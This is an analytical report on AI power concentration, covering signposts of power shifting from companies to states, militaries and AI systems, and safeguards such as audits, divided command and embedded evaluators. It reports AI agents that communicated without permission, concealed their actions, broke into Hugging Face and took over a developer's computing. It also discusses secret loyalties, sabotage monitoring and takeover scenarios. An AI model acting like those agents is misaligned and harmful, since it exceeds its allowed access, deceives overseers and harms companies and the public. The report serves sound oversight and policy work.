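OpenAI called the agents' actions in July an unintended "byproduct" of trying to solve the tests. In Cotra's personal view, the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She bases this on how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, and how ambitious and deceptive they were. A commenter on her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found hiding information useful.

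These accounts are compatible. Agents that break into a company to pass a test might try to keep control of one if a longer task seemed to require it, even if they didn't want power for its own sake. But "halfway" is hard to interpret, because there is no scale. Several things were missing in July, including any apparent wish by the agents to keep what they had taken, a serious effort to deceive people, and armed machines.

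Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a lasting network of hijacked computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even after such a takeover, AI systems would still need people to keep the computers running, and a government could eventually rebuild its networks.

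False alarms may also become a problem. After technical failures in November at Microsoft, an American aviation regulator and several other organisations, the Homeland Security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. Investigations pointed to ordinary causes, such as a software bug and a router installation.

### Are AI systems under control?

The events of July are only partly consistent with the belief that AI systems remain under effective control. Days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found agents misusing an internal system. It paused some tests, replaced the system and resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were again communicating without permission. The attack began on 11 July, but according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

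Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He calls events like this a significant loss of control. A United Nations panel uses "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In July people failed to direct or constrain the agents but could still stop them, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

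### Are AI systems actors at all?

A thousand agents may not share a purpose as conspirators do. OpenAI's agents duplicated one another's work, argued and sometimes impersonated each other. One refused to join the attack because it judged the plan malicious. Yet more than 90% of the agents active at the attack's height took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model, so they tended to react in the same way. Copies of a model may need very little persuading, whereas human plotters have to persuade soldiers who are all watching one another. This similarity could also help developers, who might be able to correct every copy at once.

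*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems are a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. Its reason is that AI already screens job applicants, decides on loans and shapes what people know, with little human involvement. The paper doesn't claim that these systems are conscious or are persons. On its view, AI resembles an institution, which can pursue an aim that none of its members chose. Others say that AI is only an instrument, so the candidates are always the people who use it.

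The loan example is weak because a bank can replace its software if it dislikes the decisions, so the software is an instrument. It is more useful to count an AI system as a candidate only if nobody who objects to its conduct can withdraw it. OpenAI's agents met that condition for a few days at most. If ministries, armies and factories all came to depend on AI systems too heavily to switch them off, those systems would count as a candidate even if they had no single aim.

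### How likely and how bad

How likely AI systems are to end up in control is a separate question from how bad that would be, though people often merge the two. A ranking of who is most likely to seize power depends only on likelihood. Severity also matters when a measure lowers one risk and raises another, as a single national AI project might.

Opinions differ widely on whether an AI takeover would be worse than a human one. Misaligned AI might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive without any say in their future. A human dictator would probably want at least some people to live well, but he could also be cruel or vengeful, and Forethought warns that he could use AI to pursue his goals long after an ordinary dictatorship would have ended. Davidson argues that one person ruling the world might be worse than an AI takeover. He also thinks that handing control to AI with good aims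 could be a great improvement, though that wouldn't be a takeover if people had agreed to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure lowers the chance of a human coup by two percentage points but raises the chance of an AI takeover by one. The measure is worth adopting only if a human dictatorship would be more than half as bad as an AI takeover.

Someone who thinks dictatorship is much less bad than AI takeover might even welcome a coup that ended the race to build AI. If a dictatorship destroyed 10% of what is at stake and an AI takeover destroyed all of it, a coup that prevented any later takeover would seem worthwhile whenever the chance of takeover without the coup was above 10%. But a plotter who removes human supervision makes it easier for AI to take power from him. If a 20% chance of takeover remained after the coup, the expected loss would be 28% (20% from takeover, plus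 10% of the remaining 80%), so the coup would help only if the chance of takeover without it was above 28%.

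## What would show that power is moving from developers to states or armed forces?

The best public evidence that power is shifting to the state would be officials repeatedly using binding orders to block new AI models from several companies. The best evidence of a shift to armed forces would be machines that one person can command and that can hold a building without soldiers. The United States has imposed one binding block, in June 2026, and no army is publicly known to have such machines. But several important changes would happen inside a company or a classified programme, where outsiders might not see them.

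### What makes a good signpost

A signpost is an event or measurement that supports one account of where power is moving over another. A useful signpost is visible to outsiders, appears before the change is complete, and is much more likely if one account is true than if the others are. If a president used robot soldiers to dissolve the legislature, that would show where power lies, but too late for anyone to act on it.

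A signpost also needs an exact definition. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a presentation for law-enforcement analysts, gives "nervous" as an example of a word that must be defined before use. "Growing government influence over AI" is also too vague, and "An official stopped a company from releasing a finished model for at least seven days" is much easier to check.

People often collect evidence for the account they favour without asking whether other accounts predict it too. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) compares evidence that fits several accounts to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not what the illness is.

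Speeches are weak signposts for this reason. The book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. It gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements, because he might threaten an attack and not carry it out, or deny planning one and then attack. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would have been better evidence, because they were more likely if Iraq was planning to retaliate.

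In a more recent example, from May 2026, a White House official dismissed talk of an executive order on reviewing new AI models as "speculation", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Donald Trump signed such an order on 2 June.

Total government spending on AI is also weak evidence, because it would rise if the state were taking control of developers, but also if ministries were just buying more software from independent companies. Kalash argues that nationalisation has already begun because governments are buying shares, subsidising firms and allocating computing power, but governments do most of these things in industries they don't control. For example, India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support, without wanting to decide what Sarvam trains.

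A binding veto over release is much stronger evidence, because a company that controls its models decides when to sell them. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June to comply with its export control, and Anthropic switched off the models.

Regulators can keep a drug off the market without running the pharmaceutical industry, so a veto over AI models doesn't by itself show that the state controls AI companies. A veto looks more like ordinary regulation if officials follow published rules and companies can challenge their decisions in court. Secret rules give officials more discretion. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) points out that in mid-October the administration still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models, so it was unclear which models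 the framework covered.

### How far should one event move an estimate?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that control of AI is passing to the state. The odds are 30 to 70, or 3:7. Then officials block a model. Suppose this had a 60% chance of happening within the year if control was passing to the state, and a 20% chance if it wasn't, so it was three times likelier in the first case. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by that ratio:

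3/7 × 60/20 = 9/7

Odds of 9:7 are a probability of 9/16, or about 56%. A rise in total spending would change the estimate much less. If it had a 95% chance of happening under state control and a 90% chance otherwise, it would raise the estimate from 30% to only about 31%.

Three independent events, each three times more likely if control was passing to the state, would raise the estimated probability of that shift from 30% to 92%. But events with the same cause aren't independent. In June 2026 the government blocked two Anthropic models, then let selected organisations use one of them, then lifted the controls. Once the block had happened, the later steps were fairly likely whoever was gaining power, so they add little evidence. Counting all three as independent would give 92%, when the evidence supports something closer to 56%, the result of counting only one.

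Some events are only partly connected. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This request involved a different company from the Anthropic block, but the same officials and probably the same worry about hacking. Its ratio should therefore reflect how much more likely the request was under state control than without it, given that the block had already happened. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the estimate from 56% to about 66%, while treating the request as fully independent would raise it to 79%.

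News reports can create the same problem. ChinaTechNews republished CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, and Constantin (2026) told the same story a day later in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. All three should probably count as one observation.

### From companies to the state

Few people have published thresholds for any of these transitions, so the ones in the tables below are judgements. If a threshold is passed, it is considerably more likely that power is moving, though the transition may not be complete.

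| Measure | Proposed threshold | Who can see it | How it could mislead | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve a release | Binding blocks on two developers within a year | Developers and customers | A company may present a block as its own caution | One US developer blocked, for 18 days |
| Who may approve a training run | Any large run that needs an official's consent | Company leaders and the officials involved | Informal advice may work like an order | No US case publicly known |
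| Who holds the most capable unreleased system | The state has a model for three months that its developer can't use freely | Developers and cleared officials | Companies may understate their best model | Probably companies |
| Which officials have exclusive access | Any official uses such a model for work other than testing it | Cleared inspectors and some legislators | Testing and use can look alike | Unknown |

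The exclusive-access row may matter most for an executive coup. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that companies will put new models in secure environments for government review. Several officials will be able to use the models there, and the companies' own employees will have limited use for 30 days. The tests are classified, and open-source models are exempt.

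If Blaze Media's report is accurate, a few officials will regularly spend up to a month with models that almost nobody else can use. The outlet is partisan, and its report repeats anonymous claims. Officials would also have a sensible reason for access, since they would be reviewing the models for security flaws, and a month is a short time in which to plan a seizure of power. Longer reviews, or political advisers joining the testers, would be more worrying.

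To help judge how dangerous exclusive access is, an observer would want to know how many months the best unreleased system is ahead of what rivals have, and how many people can use it without restrictions. These correspond to Forethought's distinction between concentration among AI projects and concentration within the leading one. For example, a six-month lead is more dangerous if five people have unrestricted access than if 3,000 employees do.

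### From the state to automated forces

| Measure | Proposed threshold | Who can see it | How it could mislead | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one person can command autonomous units | One person can send several hundred armed machines into a city without a second officer's consent | Commanders, suppliers and cleared legislators | A rule that requires consent could disappear overnight | No such force publicly known |
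| Armed machines per human operator | More than 20 in ordinary units | Foreign armies, and anyone watching a war | Makers' demonstrations may exceed normal practice | Makers advertise it; no reliable figure for units |
| Ability to hold ground without soldiers | Machines hold a building for a day in a war or exercise | Journalists, satellites and other armies | Technicians nearby may be doing much of the work | No public case |
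| Who buys, tests and commands the machines | One officer does all three | Legislators, from laws and budgets | Separate officers may all obey one person | A US command with some of these powers planned for October 2027 |

The table doesn't include the total number of drones because any army that expected a war would acquire more of them. An army with a million exploding drones and a human pilot for each may be less useful to a plotter than one with 2,000 drones that a single headquarters can direct.

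AI could also help politicians in ways that a count of weapons would not show. Daniel Filan suggested to Tom Davidson on AXRP that people should track how useful AI is for political manoeuvring and how loyal it can be to one person. Researchers can test some of this on public models, for instance by asking them to help a fictional leader get round a court ruling. But a ministry may have a less restricted version of a model that refuses such requests in public.

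### From automated forces to automated industry

| Measure | Proposed threshold | Who can see it | How it could mislead | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of robots made by robots | Human hours per robot, across all suppliers, fall by 90% | Factory owners and their suppliers | An empty factory may buy parts from crowded ones | No reliable public figure |
| Time for the world's working robots to double | Under two years, twice in a row | Trade bodies and customs offices | New kinds of robot double quickly from a tiny base | About six years |
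| Humanoids doing practical work | Half of those sold work without human help | Customers and independent testers | People may be steering them remotely | About 10% of those made in 2025 in practical use |
| Machinery as a share of national output | 5% | Anyone, from national accounts | A war or an ordinary boom could raise it | About 1% in the United States |

Changes in industry are the easiest of these to observe, because factories need land, power lines and deliveries that are hard to hide. But humanoid robot sales are a poor guide, since they could grow tenfold while most of the robots were used for entertainment.

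The share of robots made by robots is a better measure, but only if it covers the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 hours of human work to make, of which 100 are in the final factory. Removing every worker from that factory would still leave 90% of the human work.

Official statistics may arrive too late. Binder's most detailed American data cover 2017, and if output doubled every year, even a one-year delay would hide a doubling. Electricity use and machine tool orders would probably show the change sooner.

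### From people to AI systems

The most developed published proposals for indicators concern AI research and loss of control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. One is a list of what AI systems are allowed to do at each level of human approval, including none. Another is a survey of how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run or release a model. A company could also tell AI systems to sabotage experiments and record how often its monitoring catches them.

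Some of these measures, such as the number of researchers, could also help to detect a human plot. But that number could fall because a chief executive is removing witnesses, because AI systems are gaining influence, or because of ordinary cost-cutting. It is more informative when combined with other measures, such as how many people can change a model's training without a colleague's approval.

Computing's share of research spending is a better sign that machines are replacing staff than total spending is. If a company's research budget doubles, the company may just be growing. If computing rises from 60% to 95% of that budget (invented figures), machines may be replacing staff, though chips could also have become more expensive.

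*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the problem of knowing what level of such a measure means too much risk. Anthropic has published figures on AI's role in its research and on its ability to oversee AI agents, but it hasn't proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. The paper also notes that the number of defects that got past reviewers is a lagging indicator, because it rises only after reviewers have missed them.

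*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a warning method from intelligence agencies. It names seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Its warning levels run from 0, where there is no sign of any indicator, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

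The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale because the scale mixes where something happened with how serious it was. The attack began in a test, which suggests level 1, but the agents disguised their actions and broke into a real company, which suggests level 4. Whether people could still stop the agents seems a better guide to who held power, and people were still able to stop them in July.

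| Measure | Proposed threshold | Who can see it | How it could mislead | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that no human reviews | AI may start large training runs or change its own monitoring without approval | Company staff and auditors | People may approve hundreds of requests unread | No complete list publicly known |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Over half, with falling human supervision | The company | Companies may use their own AI to rate it | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 |
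| Time to notice misbehaving agents | Over a week, at two developers in a year | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Agents that nobody ever notices don't count | Eight days at OpenAI in July 2026 |
| Whether people can switch systems off | An essential service can't run for a day without its AI | The operator, during drills or failures | A backup may use the same model | No public case of AI that people couldn't stop |

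### What disclosure makes visible

Disclosure rules mostly cover AI models and reveal little about the people who control them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to a state office and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public can't read these summaries. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or very large damage, so a bloodless seizure of power might not qualify.

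Companies can reveal more in their reports when they want to. Outsiders know how much research Claude leads because Anthropic chose to publish the figure, and it could stop. A company may publish a high share of automated research to impress investors, but it has no such reason to publish how many executives have unrestricted access.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive measures, such as AI's role in high-stakes decisions and attempts by AI to subvert research. Officials might then publish only industry-wide totals. These would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a single company where five people controlled everything. Confidential reporting would also give the executive branch more information, which would help little if the head of that branch were the person trying to seize power.

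Outsiders can learn some things without anyone's permission. Chan and colleagues think independent researchers could use public sources to estimate staff numbers and how companies use their computing power. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines how human review has changed in leading open-source AI projects, whose records are public. Lawsuits, budgets and former employees reveal more, but at unpredictable times. None of these would reliably show whose instructions an unreleased model follows.

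### What does silence mean?

A lack of public reports is poor evidence that power isn't moving to states or armed forces, because the most important events may be classified or known only inside a company. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends asking why expected evidence is missing. The event may not have happened, outsiders may not normally be able to see it, someone may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. A well-planned deception would leave little obvious evidence, so analysts shouldn't rule it out until they have searched systematically.

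Secrecy matters a lot in the earlier example, where officials had a 60% chance of blocking a model within the year if control was passing to the state, and a 20% chance otherwise. If every block became public, a year without one would lower the estimated chance that control is passing to the state from 30% to about 18%. If only one block in four became public, a year with no publicly known block would lower it only to about 28%.

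A lack of public reports could even be evidence that a state is taking control. Suppose a state that was taking control kept nine in ten of its blocks secret, while one that wasn't kept only half secret. A year with no reported blocks would then raise the estimate slightly, to about 31%. Similarly, Pherson Associates list fewer reports of violence between gangs as an indicator that one gang dominates an area. If AI companies stopped having public disputes with the Pentagon, it could mean that the Pentagon had dropped its demands or that the companies had stopped refusing them.

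It is easy to take this reasoning too far. If both open conflict and silence count as evidence of a takeover, nothing could count against one. Anyone using this reasoning should therefore say in advance what a quiet year would mean and how likely a secret would be to come out. Silence is fairly reassuring if 10,000 employees would have to know the secret, because it would be likely to leak, but it offers almost no reassurance if only five people would know.

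Publishing a list of signposts also changes what people do. Pherson Associates warn that targets learn an analyst's indicators and adapt. A chief executive who knew outsiders were watching staff numbers could keep researchers on the payroll but give them nothing important to do. Signposts that are hard to fake, such as electricity use or a law that Congress has passed, should therefore count for more than figures a company reports about itself.

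An AI developer could state every month that no government had ordered it to retrain a model in secret, so that a missing statement would suggest it had received such an order. Some internet companies have published similar notices saying that they had received no secret surveillance orders. A government might forbid these statements or dispute their legality. They also wouldn't expose a company leader who was secretly retraining the model for himself, because he could truthfully keep publishing them.

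## Which safeguards must be in place before each stage?

A safeguard has to be in place before the actor it restrains is strong enough to refuse it, and survive that actor's later attempts to remove it. Rules for company leaders therefore need to come before AI does most of the research. Rules for heads of state need to come before officials control the models, and above all before the army automates. Rules for factories can probably wait longest.

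Safeguards are easiest to adopt early, when people have the least reason to adopt them. While no large groups of armed robots exist, a president loses no power by accepting a rule that two officers must approve every order to such a group. Once he commands 10,000 armed robots, the rule would limit his power, and he would be better able to resist it. The danger would be obvious by then, but that might not be enough to get the rule adopted.

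How long a safeguard lasts depends on who has to agree to remove it. Forethought contrasts laws, which are hard to pass or repeal, with company policies, which are easy to adopt or drop. A safeguard that a determined leader could remove is still worth having. It may stop leaders who would try to seize power only if it were easy, and removing it can alert other people, provided they can see it happen.

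| In place before | Safeguard | Who could remove it | US status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Audits for secret loyalties | The company, unless a law requires them | Outside evaluators work at two companies, mostly on other problems |
| Automated AI research | Security that binds executives | The chief executive or the board | Mostly company policy |
| Automated AI research | Logged internal use | The chief executive, if the company keeps the only copy | Mostly company policy |
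| State control | Contract terms | The company, or officials who change supplier | The Pentagon has excluded a company that insisted on its terms |
| State control | Legislative oversight | The majority in Congress; officials can also withhold information | New committee leaders promise investigations |
| State control | Access for several branches | The executive, which runs the classified tests | No regular access for Congress or courts publicly known |
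| Automated forces | Several AI suppliers | The Pentagon | No binding rule publicly known |
| Automated forces | Divided command | The president, unless a law requires it | Planned command would give one officer more powers |
| Automated forces | Machines that refuse unlawful orders | Whoever can retrain them | No published requirement known |
| Automated industry | Control of factories that could make weapons | Legislators, or officials who grant exemptions | The main AI bills cover models |
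| Automated industry | Rules on ownership | Legislators, or a ruler who ignores them | Proposals only |

### Before AI does most of the research

Auditors need more than the finished model to find a secret loyalty. Forethought wants them to see the model's internals, its training data, its training code and the detailed history of changes to that code. Planting a loyalty might take unusual techniques, which would be easier to spot in the code than in the model's answers.

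Security rules also have to apply to the chief executive. A company could require several people's approval before anyone uses a model without restrictions. It could also compute a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and keep copies of the fingerprint in several places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, so an auditor could use it to check that the model an army runs is the one they examined. It wouldn't reveal a loyalty planted during training, so it is only useful together with an audit.

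Logs are needed because some dangerous requests are legitimate. For example, a researcher might build a disloyal model to test whether auditors can find it. Forethought suggests allowing such work by default, logging it, and later comparing it with the person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need approval from more people. Anthropic's safety roadmap includes the goal of recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for insider threats, according to the trade site Blockchain News. But that AI might not report a chief executive who controlled it, so someone outside the company should hold a copy of the records.

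A company can test these safeguards by asking a team to act like a disloyal executive and try to plant a loyalty in the AI. Forethought also wants different teams of people to control different parts of development, even after AI could do all the work. Companies should agree to this early, while they still need those people for development, because later they would be paying them mainly to watch the company's leaders.

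### Before officials control the models

Forethought favors contract terms partly because a government can't rewrite them alone. A company could, for instance, forbid partisan use of its models. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials who dislike a company's terms can exclude the company. Terms protect much better if every serious supplier has to include them, which probably requires Congress to write them into procurement law.

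Congress may oversee AI more actively. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the government's ties to them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI incidents. It plans to do this through its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, but such contacts are a poor substitute for a legal right to see what the systems can do.

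Forethought says trusted people in the legislature, the executive and outside government should get the same access to AI models as the head of state and the company's executives. If a model is too dangerous to share that widely, they should at least be able to read the logs of how others use it. A single national project would need these rules in its founding law, along with oversight by courts and ideally by allied countries, because its head would be much harder to restrain once the project was running.

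### Before the army automates

Buying drones from five manufacturers doesn't protect an army if all five use the same developer's AI to design or pilot them. Forethought therefore wants armies to rely on several AI projects as well as several manufacturers.

It describes two ways to divide command. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of machines could act together only after several people approved the order, and a court might also be able to veto it. If ten officers each controlled a tenth of the machines, and machines outside the plot defended the lawful government, a plotter among the ten would need five of the others to outnumber the defenders. This division would offer little protection if the president could replace all ten officers in an afternoon.

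Machines that refuse unlawful orders need some way to settle unclear cases. Training them to follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules would give those people too much power, since they might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text. An appointed committee could interpret the rules, but a president would want to choose its members.

Forethought offers a more speculative idea, a ban on autonomous weapons firing at citizens inside their own country. This would be easier to apply, but the country would have to keep enough human soldiers to deal with an uprising on their own, and machines could still surround a parliament without firing.

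Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. But a plotter who captured the switch could disable the machines defending the government and win with a small force, so control of the switch would need to be divided too.

Congress has a good opportunity to require divided command, since the Pentagon needs its approval for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

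### Before factories run themselves

Forethought proposes close supervision of any factory that could quickly and discreetly switch from making ordinary drones or robots to making weapons, even if its stated purpose is civilian. Private companies would need government supervision to research weapons that could enable a coup, and the government's own projects would answer to the legislature as well as the executive.

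The time between inspections would have to be shorter than the time a plotter needs to build an army. Suppose a plant needs 10 days to switch to weapons, can then make 500 armed drones a day, and needs 10,000 to threaten the capital. That takes 30 days, so an inspection every three months could miss the whole effort. Doubling the plant's output would cut the time to 20 days. Fast-growing factories would probably need inspectors or sensors on site all the time.

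Ownership rules address a slower danger than a coup. Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she mainly imagines the leading organisations gaining power by turning the public against their opponents and making deals, without robot armies. Safeguards against coups would do little to prevent that. Limiting how much of the automated economy one person can own might help, as might public ownership of shares, but legislators would have to act before the owners became rich enough to block them.

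### Counting backwards

If a stage is *T* months away, and a law takes *p* months to pass and *a* months to put into practice, work has to start within *T* − *p* − *a* months. Suppose a law on automated forces takes 18 months to pass and another 24 to put into practice, because officials have to write rules, train inspectors and change weapons contracts. If automated forces are 48 months away, work must start within 6 months. If they are 30 months away, work should have started 12 months ago. The other durations in this table are also illustrative.

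| Measure | Months to agree | Months to apply | Latest start if forces are 48 months away | Latest start if forces are 30 months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law | 18 | 24 | In 6 months | 12 months ago |
| Clause in the annual defence bill | 12 | 18 | In 18 months | Now |
| Contract terms | 6 | 6 | In 36 months | In 18 months |

Nobody knows which column is right, so it makes sense to start the slow and fast measures together. If work on both began now, contract terms could apply after 12 months and give some protection until the law was ready after 42 months.

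An estimate of eighteen months to pass a law may not be too pessimistic. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft federal law by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. They introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, but in early December Congress still hadn't passed it and Trahan was rewriting it.

A law that restrains the president could take longer, because he can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Donald Trump's term ends about 25 months after December 2026. If his veto stood, his successor signed the law at once and putting it into effect took 24 months, it would be ready 49 months after December 2026, too late even if automated forces are 48 months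 away.

Acting early also has a drawback, because details go out of date. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, combined with a test of the company's revenue or research spending, and warned that dangerous models may need less computing power over time. Letting officials update the threshold would solve this, but it would also give the executive branch more discretion over which companies the law covers.

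### How long have safeguards lasted?

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May. Frequent revisions don't always weaken a policy, but they show how easily a company can change its own rules.

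This is strong evidence against relying on one company's promise, because competition will probably be fiercest when AI begins to automate research. But a promise can still have effects after the company drops it. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But California's law doesn't require developers to promise a pause.

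Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is a more recent test. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match this. In October six people from METR got offices, computers and internal access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions. METR still can't see the model's architecture, which could matter in a search for secret loyalties.

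OpenAI's version is more limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list. One assessor, Transluce, has six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research has four months. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships, and that no standards for such work exist yet. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

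Apollo's assessments might also miss a model that is secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive. They check whether models work against their developers' intentions, and this model would be doing what the chief executive intended.

Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, and that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies. The first objection holds unless a law requires the access. But removing an evaluator's access is more visible when the evaluator has the right to publish. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can state publicly what it wasn't able to assess, so an executive who narrowed its access would probably attract attention.

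State laws have held up better, though not everywhere. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override some of them. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

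Companies and the federal government can pressure states into weakening or dropping AI safeguards without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. In Utah, a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

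The laws of California, New York and Illinois are in a stronger position, partly because developers have accepted much of what they require. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends all three as the foundation of a federal law, but also recommends that this law override state rules on the same risks. The three state laws are too new to provide much evidence of how well they work. California's has applied for less than a year, and New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

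Congress is the main threat to state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws stand. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, criticised a proposed three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). If automated forces were 30 months away, they would arrive before the freeze ended.

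### Restraining companies can strengthen the president

A federal licence for new models would restrain company leaders, but it would also let a president reward friendly companies and punish others. Letting companies refuse military work restrains the president, but it gives their leaders more power over the armed forces. Someone who worries only about the president, or only about company leaders, may therefore support a measure that makes the other more dangerous.

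OpenAI's proposal is meant to avoid giving the president a veto over model releases. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block them. Companies would still decide whether to release them, which is in OpenAI's interest. The president's appointees would still learn about new models early, because CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official.

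A better approach is to give power to people neither side controls, such as judges, opposition legislators, state officials and evaluators who can publish. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A president can't simply order a state attorney general to drop a case, and the case gives him no new power over the company.

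One test of each safeguard is whether it would still work if the president and the company's leader were allies. Under the White House accord, audit reports go to committees of company boards, and boards can give in to pressure. On 17 November the board of Nvidia, one of the signatories, said it didn't intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. According to Lau and colleagues, the board reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

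Sending the same report to several recipients would make it less likely that everyone ignores it. If three recipients each had a 30% chance (an illustrative figure) of ignoring a warning and decided independently, the chance that all three ignored it would be 2.7%. If one person had appointed all three, the chance could be close to 30%.

### What helps at every stage?

Law-following AI and broad access to AI are attractive safeguards because the order of the stages is uncertain, and both would help whichever stage came first. An AI system that won't help anyone break the law is an obstacle to a chief executive planning a hack, a president ignoring a court, or a general planning a coup. Developers can start training models to follow the law without waiting for Congress.

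Planting a secret loyalty in an AI may not be illegal, so it needs a separate ban. A head of state could also remove checks on their power lawfully, or change the law first. Forethought would therefore also train government AI to refuse work that serves one politician or party rather than the institution's official purpose. Anyone who can retrain the models could remove all these refusals, so the audits and security rules still matter.

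Broad access is harder to reverse, but it also allows more people to attempt a seizure, so Forethought would vary the access by skill:

- political and strategic skills should usually go to the public
- hacking skills should go first to people who protect critical systems
- AI research skills should go to employees and auditors
- several government bodies should oversee military skills, without sharing them widely

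In China, most of these safeguards would depend on the ruler's permission, because no court or legislature could enforce them against him. Forethought limits its analysis of safeguards to democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply elsewhere.

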